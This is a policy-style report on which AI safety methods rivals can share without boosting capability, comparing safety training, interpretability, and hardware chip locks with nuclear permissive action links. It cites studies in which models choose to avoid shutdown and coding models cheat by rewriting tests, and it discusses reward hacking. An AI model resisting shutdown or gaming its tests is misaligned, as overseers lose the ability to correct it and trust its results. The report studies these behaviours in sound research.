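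capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + w₂ × (score on test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ran from −7.56 for a model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time. For each safety benchmark, the researchers then ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −100% (exactly opposite) to 100% (identical).

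| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers in conversation that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
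| RMS calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attack prompts written by people | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 68% on average. The first five tests in the table therefore behave like capability tests, as do about half of all the safety benchmarks in the study. Bias, calibration and resistance to jailbreaks were largely independent of capability. Sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increased as models became more capable.

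GPQA illustrates the confusion. It is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. Other researchers use the same questions simply to test reasoning, and count a lower score after safety training as a drawback of the training.

Ren and colleagues criticize preference training, setting out the objection that it teaches "business alignment" by fitting a model to people's tastes in summaries, code and copy editing. People prefer competent answers, so a developer who trains on their preferences is partly training for competence. This objection describes the InstructGPT data fairly but doesn't fit Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons well.

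People who cite the study tend to overlook that it compares different models and doesn't test what a technique does to any one of them. The 81% for TruthfulQA means that stronger models tend to avoid misconceptions, not that a method for avoiding misconceptions would make a model better at mathematics. Nor does the low figure for jailbreaks mean that a developer can train a model to resist them without drawbacks.

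A score can also rise for both reasons at once. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its MT-Bench score for a first reply rose from 6.99 to 7.66 out of 10. The underlying model was the same, so the gain came from training alone, but someone who saw only the two scores couldn't tell whether the model was better behaved or more capable.

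### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and safety training can damage that habit. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions. That training had raised the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%. It had also made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

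Huang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. In one version, every example had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%, below the original chat model's score. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model went from 12 correct answers to 4. The other version used the SafeChain dataset, whose examples contained long reasoning about each request. The reasoning average then fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful requests.

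Two other models of the same size gave similar results, with one exception. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and when Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, its GPQA score fell by only one point. They suggested that safety examples do less damage when they resemble text the model would have written itself.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. Ordinary training on short refusals cut its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. The researchers then had the model put each safety example into its own words before training on it, and kept the original wording wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task. With this method, the average fell only to 48.7%, while the share of safe responses on three tests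 was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training. Much of the loss in reasoning seems to have come from training the model on text that wasn't in its own style.

They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. They infer that the model already had the relevant knowledge and that the examples merely activated it. If so, refusal training, like helpfulness training, mostly changes which existing abilities a model uses.

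Rewriting the examples reduced the tax without removing it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report the best result so far. They calculate two directions at every step of training. One is the change in the weights that would most improve safety, s, and the other is the change that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, which happens when their product s·r is negative, they correct the safety direction:

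corrected s = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

Suppose a model had only two weights, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2). The safety step would lower the second weight, but improving reasoning requires raising it. Here s·r is −2 and |r|² is 4, so the corrected step is (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The correction removes only the part of the safety step that would hurt reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, but the leftover damage should stay small as long as the steps are small.

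The table below shows the results from the three studies. Each study used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Safety training | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B (Huang and colleagues) | Short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B (Huang and colleagues) | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-7B (Xie and colleagues) | Short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
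| s1.1-7B (Xie and colleagues) | Short refusals in the model's own words | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 7B (Sun and colleagues) | Corrected steps plus reasoning practice | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 14B (Sun and colleagues) | Corrected steps plus reasoning practice | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The reasoning practice consisted of problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, which Sun and colleagues included in the safety training, with rewards for correct answers. When they left these problems out for the 7-billion-parameter model, its score on one mathematics test dropped from 93.1% to 90.6%. So the method avoids lowering average scores partly because capability training makes up for the loss. Even with the full method, the same model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss that the averages don't show.

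Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which a customer would notice before a small drop in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless requests that looked harmful before safety training, and 48% afterwards. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22% but lowered safety by about three points.

Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that developers may resist a safeguard that makes their system work less well. The Army resisted Sandia's extra switch for the same reason. Sharing a crude refusal dataset gives a rival no new capability, but the rival has good reason not to use it. Sharing the method that a rival would gladly adopt also means sharing how to train a model to reason.

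### Teaching alignment during pretraining

All of these methods change a model after it has learned most of what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tried to influence a model's behavior earlier, during the long first round of training on text. Many stories and articles on the internet describe AI systems that deceive or turn on people, and the researchers suspected that models learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to behave.

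Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For one model, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chooses the right action. The documents were news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and fiction. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it.

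The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with added synthetic documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't simply memorized the answers. Removing most of the existing text about AI had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%. The benefit of the added documents remained after both models went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

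Capability fell slightly. The average score over seven benchmarks dropped from 49% to 45% when the researchers included the documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them only near the end. The score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%, while the score for following instructions didn't change. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained each one only once, and some of the difference may be chance.

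The alignment result has weaknesses as well. A model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean it has no consistent tendency either way. Picking the right option on a short written test is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. But the documents teach a model how an AI should act and contain little that would help it prove a theorem or design a weapon. Of the methods here that improve behavior, this one seems to add the least capability.

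### What raises capability and what lowers it

None of these studies found that training a model to refuse or to behave well gave it much new knowledge or reasoning ability. The gains came from training for helpfulness, which mostly made the model's existing abilities easier to use and the model more suitable to sell. The claim that safety can't be separated from capability is therefore too broad.

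| Technique | Knowledge and reasoning | Ease of access | Fitness for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training for helpfulness | Little change in large models, lower in small ones | Higher | Much higher |
| Refusal training on ready-made examples | Lower, sometimes by more than half | Not measured | Safer, but probably less useful |
| Refusal training in the model's own words | Somewhat lower | Not measured | Not measured |
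| Safety training with reasoning practice | About the same on average | Not measured | Safer, but refuses more harmless requests |
| Alignment documents in pretraining | Slightly lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Training with rewards for correct answers | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The table includes the item in the last row because it is part of the most successful fix for the safety tax, though it isn't itself a safety technique. A giver who wanted to avoid strengthening a rival would have more reason to worry about sharing this item than any other in the table.

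It is unclear how far these results apply to today's strongest models. The largest model in any of the studies, DeepSeek's R1, has 671 billion parameters and is nearly two years old. Sun and colleagues report only one general capability test for it, on which safety training lowered the score from 86.6% to 85.3%. Most of the other models have fewer than 60 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that whether training raised or lowered capability depended on model size, so a figure from a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for a much larger one.

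Small differences in scores deserve little weight. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 30-point drop that Huang and colleagues found is surely real, but a change of one or two points could come from the wording of the prompts. The benchmarks in these studies also don't measure whether people would pay for the model, which is most of what made InstructGPT important.

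## Which AI safety methods can be shared without raising capability

The training methods measured so far all change the model, but much other safety work does not. Counting the chips in a data center and guarding a file of weights are both AI safety work, and neither makes a model better at mathematics. A government considering whether to "share AI safety" therefore has to decide separately for each method.

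### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues provide a framework for judging which AI safety methods can be shared. They start with four risks of working with a rival country on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, which a country would regret if it hoped to be the only one to benefit. It might help the rival in particular. It might expose secrets outside AI. For example, two countries studying how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do would have to describe their own digital infrastructure to each other. Or it might give one side an opportunity to do harm, for instance by misusing computers that the other provided for safety research.

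Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas for these four risks. Verification means checking claims about AI systems or hardware, such as how much computing a training run used. Protocols are written standards and agreed practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of how capable or safe a model is. They judge verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't rule out the other two.

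They favor verification because it mostly confirms or refutes what one side has already stated. Checking a developer's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification, whereas finding out what data it used is assessment. A method for confirming the size of a training run doesn't help anyone train a better model. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. Its members let one another's aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see.

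Protocols are low-risk to share because they record what both sides already know. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country had to hand over any technology.

Infrastructure is difficult to share without raising capability because a cluster of chips bought for safety research can train any kind of model. Evaluations raise a subtler problem. Testers often need special techniques to get a model's best performance, and those techniques also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," which greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

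These arguments are sound, but they concern only risk. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave aside how much good each kind of cooperation would do, which favors areas where developers share little. The reason to give a rival nuclear lock designs was that it might not have good ones. Sharing a protocol limited to common knowledge leaks no secrets, but for the same reason a careless developer can't learn from it a technique that only its rival has.

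Sharing well-known methods can still be useful if people aren't applying them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It adopts Bucknall and colleagues' approach under the name "areas of mutual interest" and compares these areas to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. Its first example is a risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer has to act. The United States might even be the recipient of some protocols. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still discussing.

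Many verification methods don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter on each chip, were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, but they don't cover computers that a developer owns. Electricity use can reveal a large computing site but can't by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation. So sharing verification methods would mostly mean developing them together. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that joint work on chips could require detailed knowledge of existing hardware, which countries may want to keep secret.

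The framework's largest gap is that its four areas don't include alignment training or interpretability. Bucknall and colleagues never rate RLHF, even though they use it as an example of a capability externality. Their favorable view of verification and protocols therefore doesn't support giving alignment techniques to a rival.

### Three routes from safety to capability

RAND does consider those techniques, and describes three ways in which safety work can make AI more capable.

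The most direct is dual use, in which the recipient applies the method unchanged to another purpose, as with RLHF.

Developers can also repurpose a shared safety method to raise capability. For example, a developer could use a cyberattack test to train the skill it measures. Such a test might consist of practice computers to break into and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. Training with automatic rewards needs the same two parts, so the developer only has to reward the model each time it breaks in.

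Developers already have the tools to train a model on a hacking test with an automatic checker. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes training a model by reinforcement learning in environments that range from olympiad-level programming to searching companies' financial filings, and such a test could be added as another.

A giver can reduce the danger by sharing only part of a test. It could share the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, or the scores of its own models, and keep the tasks and the checking program private. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations of secure environments in which one party can test a model without revealing the test data. But even a score alone helps a developer who wants a dangerous model somewhat, because the developer can use it to tell whether the latest version is an improvement.

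The last route RAND describes is insight, where researchers study a model to make it safer and what they learn gives someone else an idea for a better one. RAND says that interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired model designs that were more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

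### From an interpretability finding to commercial models

RAND doesn't name its cases, but one is well documented. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads," components of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has already mentioned Harold Agnew, an induction head helps the model predict "Agnew" when "Harold" appears again. The researchers argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

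The models they studied were transformers, the design behind nearly all language models at the time. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. A competing design, the state space model, keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each word:

new summary = A × old summary + B × new word

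The computation required then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. But state space models were worse at language, and nobody was sure why.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, drew on the work on induction heads to test small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then the letter "a," and has to answer "2." In the second, it has to recall which symbol came right after a special marker. Models using attention scored perfectly on both. The better of two existing state space models scored 86% on the first task and 36% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what followed a particular symbol and to compare symbols far apart in a text.

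They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. It makes three versions of its input, called Q, K and V, and combines them using two state space models:

output = Q × SSM₂( SSM₁(K) × V )

In the example, SSM₁ delays its input by one step, so when the layer reads "2" it still has the preceding "a." Multiplying by V adds the "2" to memory because it followed an "a." SSM₂ keeps it there while the layer reads the other pairs. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q outputs the "2." H3 scored 99.8% on the pairs and 100% on the marker.

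It also did better on real text. The table below gives each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better. All the models had about 125 million parameters and the same amount of training.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D, an existing state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another existing one | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
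| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 performed almost as well as the transformer, and a version with two attention layers outperformed it. Larger versions of this hybrid generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

Other developers built on the design. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) simplified H3 and let the update rule depend on the word being read, so that the model can keep important words and drop the rest. They again used the induction-head task to explain what earlier models lacked. Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. In 2025 the Chinese company Tencent deployed a model with 560 billion parameters, 57 Mamba layers and only 7 attention layers. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (Tencent, 2025) reports that this model ran 1.8 times as fast as the company's previous model, a pure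 transformer. The Nemotron models NVIDIA released in 2026 also combine Mamba and attention.

So an interpretability finding contributed to a design that a major Chinese developer was using about three years later. It is harder to tell how much it contributed, and the bottom two rows of the table are a reason for caution. An older state space model with two attention layers had already beaten the transformer, and H3 improved on that by only 0.2. This mixed type is the one Tencent and NVIDIA use. Interpretability research produced a good diagnosis, but the state space models, the software that made them fast and Mamba's selective memory came from other research.

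A government would have found this hard to predict. An official reviewing the induction-head research in 2022 would have found an explanation of how models copy words, but no method for making models cheaper to run. A PAL design carried little risk of this kind, because studying a coded switch is unlikely to give anyone an idea for a more powerful bomb.

### Locks on weights and chips

The closest AI counterparts to nuclear locks protect a model's files and the chips it runs on. Bucknall and colleagues list standards for weight security among the protocols that rivals could develop together. Each company would keep its own defenses confidential, but rivals could share specifications for tamper-resistant hardware and ways for an outsider to confirm, without access to a company's weights, that the company protects them. Countries have similarly agreed on common encryption standards while building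 their own equipment. These standards and methods don't make a model more capable, though careless sharing could reveal weaknesses in existing defenses.

Securing model weights is like guarding the vault that holds a nuclear weapon. A permissive action link (PAL) still keeps the weapon from being used after a thief gets past the guards, but stolen weights have no such protection and will run on any suitable computer.

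Several researchers have therefore proposed building the lock into the chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) describe AI chips that would start a large job only after several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body, had approved it with digital signatures. They call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. They cite PALs as the precedent, describing them as locks that need more than one authorized person. The similarity is looser than that description suggests, because an early PAL checked a single code, and any rule requiring two people had to come from how the military handled the code.

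Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out how a chip lock could operate. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each following the same procedure:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs that number with a secret key and sends the signature back as a license.
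4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old license. The block can check a signature without knowing the secret key, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no key to steal. Each block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as routing data, so cutting out the blocks would ruin the chip. Weapon designers had a similar aim when they buried later PALs deep inside the warhead. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

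Permission to use a chip has to expire automatically because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a hidden, shielded building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes offline licensing for exported chips. Each license would unlock a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip would shut down or slow down until its operator got another license.

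*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes, as Ansari describes it, a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of scattered circuits, but an attacker would have to defeat only that enclosure.

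None of these locks is close to use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into service. The plan also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that may stop being true at about the same time. Until the locks are ready, governments have cruder options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes unplugging chips and letting the other side confirm it with cameras or inspections.

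### What a chip lock leaves untouched

A chip lock controls who may use computing power and how much, but not how a model behaves once it runs. Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that no mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI." Hardware might enforce narrower rules, such as a ban on training with biological data. But every party could approve a training run in good faith and still get a model that deceives its users. The locks the security commission proposed for autonomous weapons have the same limit.

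Approving a training run is also harder than releasing a weapon code. The person entering a PAL code needs to know only that the order is valid. A party voting on a training run has to judge whether the run is dangerous, which may require details that the developer wants to keep secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for proving a statement true without revealing the information behind it, might help. They also warn that any party with a veto could block useful work.

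Chip locks would divide control differently from the nuclear transfers that advocates cite. The PALs on American weapons in Europe kept those weapons under American control, but Soviet engineers who built a lock from American designs would have set their own codes. A chip lock with foreign key holders is closer to the European case, because it would give one rival's government some control over the other's computers. Petrie's paper leaves open who would hold the keys, which is probably the hardest question for two rivals.

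An attacker could also use the lock to disable many chips at once. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them, and recommends keeping backups in several places. By contrast, a PAL that disables its warhead after too many wrong codes affects only that warhead.

### Nine methods compared

The safest methods to share mostly act on chips, files or procedures. But advocates of sharing usually want to change how a rival's models behave, and methods that do this tend either to make the models more capable or to be easy to undo. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove most of its safeguards fairly easily.

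They identify filtering the training data as a partial exception. If a developer removes texts that would help someone make a biological weapon, the model is never trained on them. Filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and it resembles the early American practice of storing a bomb without its nuclear capsule. A shared filter would reduce the information the recipient's model has about one dangerous subject, but it would also show the recipient which texts the giver considers dangerous. It protects mainly against misuse by people and does little to stop a model from deceiving its operator.

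The ratings below are rough judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Method | Capability gain for the recipient | Information exposed | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training method | Potentially large, because it can reward any skill | How the giver trains its models | None |
| Refusal examples | None, and often a loss | Which requests the giver considers dangerous | Early PAL, also fairly easy to bypass |
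| Training data filter | None, with a loss in the filtered subject | Which texts the giver considers dangerous | Bomb stored without its nuclear capsule |
| Interpretability findings | Usually none, occasionally a better model design | How the giver's models work inside | None |
| Tests of dangerous skills | Small, but larger if the recipient trains on them | Threats the giver worries about, and ways to get more out of a model | None |
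| Incident reports and risk thresholds | Almost none | Little, if the details stay general | Rules for handling weapons |
| Weight-security standards | None | Possible weaknesses in the giver's defenses | Guarded vault |
| Verification of computing use | Almost none | Chip designs and data center layouts | Seals and cameras on stored warheads |
| Chip lock with several key holders | None | Chip designs, and plans for each large training run | PAL on American weapons in Europe |

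## How fast each kind of knowledge spreads

Neither a chip lock nor a set of refusal examples would make a rival's models more capable, but the examples would spread much faster. A developer can download them in a minute and train on them the same day. Its engineers would need drawings, a chip factory and probably years of help from people who had built a lock before to make a working one. How a method spreads largely determines whether the giver can choose who receives it and whether a head start is worth protecting.

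### Ding's theory and the nuclear cases

States that know how to prevent accidental nuclear detonations often don't teach others, even though an accident could hurt everyone. The usual explanations are political, but Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that the technology matters too. An engineer can pass on a simple device by describing the idea, because a competent colleague can work out the rest. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working with someone who already has it. Sandia could have shared a drawing of its small safety switch quickly, but the drawing wouldn't have taught other engineers to machine a piston to within 20 millionths of an inch. Passing on that sort of skill takes long-standing contact between engineers, which governments have to be willing to allow.

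The basic PAL, a coded switch in an arming circuit, was simple enough to describe. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered PALs for weapons assigned to NATO, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American scientists also discussed the idea with Soviet colleagues at meetings in 1962 and 1963. In Ding's account, this was enough for Soviet engineers to design a lock for their own warheads without seeing an American weapon or showing anyone a Soviet one.

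Monitoring stored warheads was harder. Between 1994 and 2007, American and Russian laboratories built a system for monitoring warhead containers. The engineers had to work together for years to agree on what the system should do and how its parts should behave, but they did not exchange code, and each side could keep its own software private. Laboratories can therefore decide to share know-how without also deciding to share files.

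China is the one case here in which sharing failed. Ding dates the failure from 1990 to 1999, when China asked for PALs and didn't get them, but China had also asked earlier. Hecker recounts that Harold Agnew visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982 and returned with a request for help with PALs. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought this was very shortsighted. By the 1990s, the newer American PALs were deep inside the warhead, which made them harder to share.

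China's weapons seem to have needed safer designs as well as locks. In 1994 Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues concluded that China had built its arsenal for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. The designs apparently weren't one-point safe, so an accidental explosion starting at a single point in the chemical explosive might have produced a nuclear yield. Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make improvements. A country that knows a safer explosive exists still has much to do before it has a warhead that works with it. China claimed to have used insensitive high explosive in a nuclear device only after a test on July 29, 1996, 21 years after Livermore's first report on TATB, the usual compound.

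RAND attributes the failure with China to a lack of earlier contact, as Ding's theory would suggest. Hecker's history only partly supports this, because it describes a good deal of contact. A leading designer of China's hydrogen bomb visited Los Alamos in 1988, and two years later the head of the Los Alamos weapons program toured Lop Nur. In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang, where the hosts were particularly interested in cooperating on weapons safety. The State Department then limited cooperation to nonproliferation and safeguards, the methods for tracking nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the program, and Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the program collapsed.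 The lack of contact was therefore partly a result of Washington's caution and can't fully explain that caution.

Where Washington did allow long visits, knowledge spread much as Ding would predict. In 1981 the Chinese vice premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, a Los Alamos physicist, how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of bright young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year. Los Alamos began to take long-term Chinese visitors. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed extended stays at American laboratories to study safeguards, and Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of China's own system.

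Some of these relationships outlasted the official program. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes work on nuclear and radiological terrorism that a Stanford center did with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, and traces it to long-standing ties between the two countries' scientists.

### From paper to outside use

An AI paper can be copied instantly, but putting its method to use takes longer. The dates of a few well-known methods give a rough idea of how much longer.

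Stanford researchers introduced DPO, the method that trains directly on pairs of answers, in May 2023. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that it worked about as well as older methods, or better, with "virtually no tuning." Much of the expertise in reinforcement learning lies in that tuning, so DPO reduced the need for experienced staff. In October 2023 the AI company Hugging Face used DPO to train a small chat model, which *Zephyr* (2023) describes. By March 2025 the literature was large enough for *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

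Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, traveled the other way, from China to the West. DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method at the time, called PPO, trains a second large network to predict how good an answer will turn out to be, and rewards the model for beating the prediction. GRPO drops that network. The model answers the same question many times, and the average score of those answers serves as the prediction:

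advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With this method, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

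GRPO needs less memory because it stores one fewer large network, which helps anyone short of chips. But it seems to have attracted limited attention abroad until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed how far such training could go. A month later, Meta researchers used it in SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair software. The resulting model solved 41% of the problems on a standard test, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, now teaches GRPO alongside the older algorithms.

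Western safety researchers also use GRPO. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used it to train an OpenAI open-weight model to follow a written constitution, with Anthropic's Claude as the judge. If any government had tried to keep GRPO from its rivals in 2024, it would have been China's, and it would have been withholding a tool that American researchers later used for alignment.

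OpenAI published deliberative alignment in December 2024. The method trains a reasoning model to recall the relevant safety rules and think them through before it answers. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) calls it the first method of its kind and lists several teams that then built similar datasets for models distilled from DeepSeek's. *RealSafe-R1* (April 2025), by a team that included researchers at Tsinghua University, took a related approach. The team had DeepSeek-R1 write 15,000 examples of safety reasoning that ended in a refusal. Training on these made the R1 models much safer and largely preserved their reasoning ability, though the models sometimes refused harmless requests.

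*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) is the most recent example and the simplest. It addresses the risk that a model that learns to cheat on its coding tests during training may also misbehave elsewhere. The paper proposes telling the model to misbehave during training, then removing the instruction when people use it. The model then learns to cheat when told to, which should make it less likely to cheat in general.

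*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes a rough mathematical model of the effect:

change in cheating without the instruction = k × (cheating after training − cheating before training, both measured with the instruction)

Here k is how far the training carries over to prompts without the instruction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time without the instruction and 80% when told to, and training raises the rate to 100%. Training without the instruction would add 95 percentage points. Training with it adds only 20, so even if k is 1, the model then cheats 25% of the time without the instruction. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training by checking which one makes the untrained model cheat most.

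A second group described the same technique that October, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The group had tested it only in training on fixed examples and was unsure whether it would work with reinforcement learning. Anthropic soon had evidence that it did. The company's study of its real coding environments found inoculation prompting to be one of three effective remedies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The UK's AI Security Institute followed up on that study in Golechha, Black and Bloom's *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, and released its own code, data and model checkpoints.

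In March 2026, *Countdown-Code* applied the technique to two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by rewriting the test. They cheated nearly every time during training with the instruction, but almost stopped when it was removed.

| Method | Published | An early outside use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | May 2023 | Zephyr, October 2023 | 5 months |
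| GRPO | February 2024 | SWE-RL, February 2025 | 12 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | RealSafe-R1, April 2025 (related method) | 4 months |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Countdown-Code, March 2026 | 5 months |

The real delays were probably shorter, because people need time to run experiments and write them up, and a company may adopt a method without telling anyone. But these methods were successful, and many others never catch on. "Within a few months" is a fair summary for an idea that fits in a paragraph, like the one McNaughton conveyed in his speech.

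### What a paper leaves out

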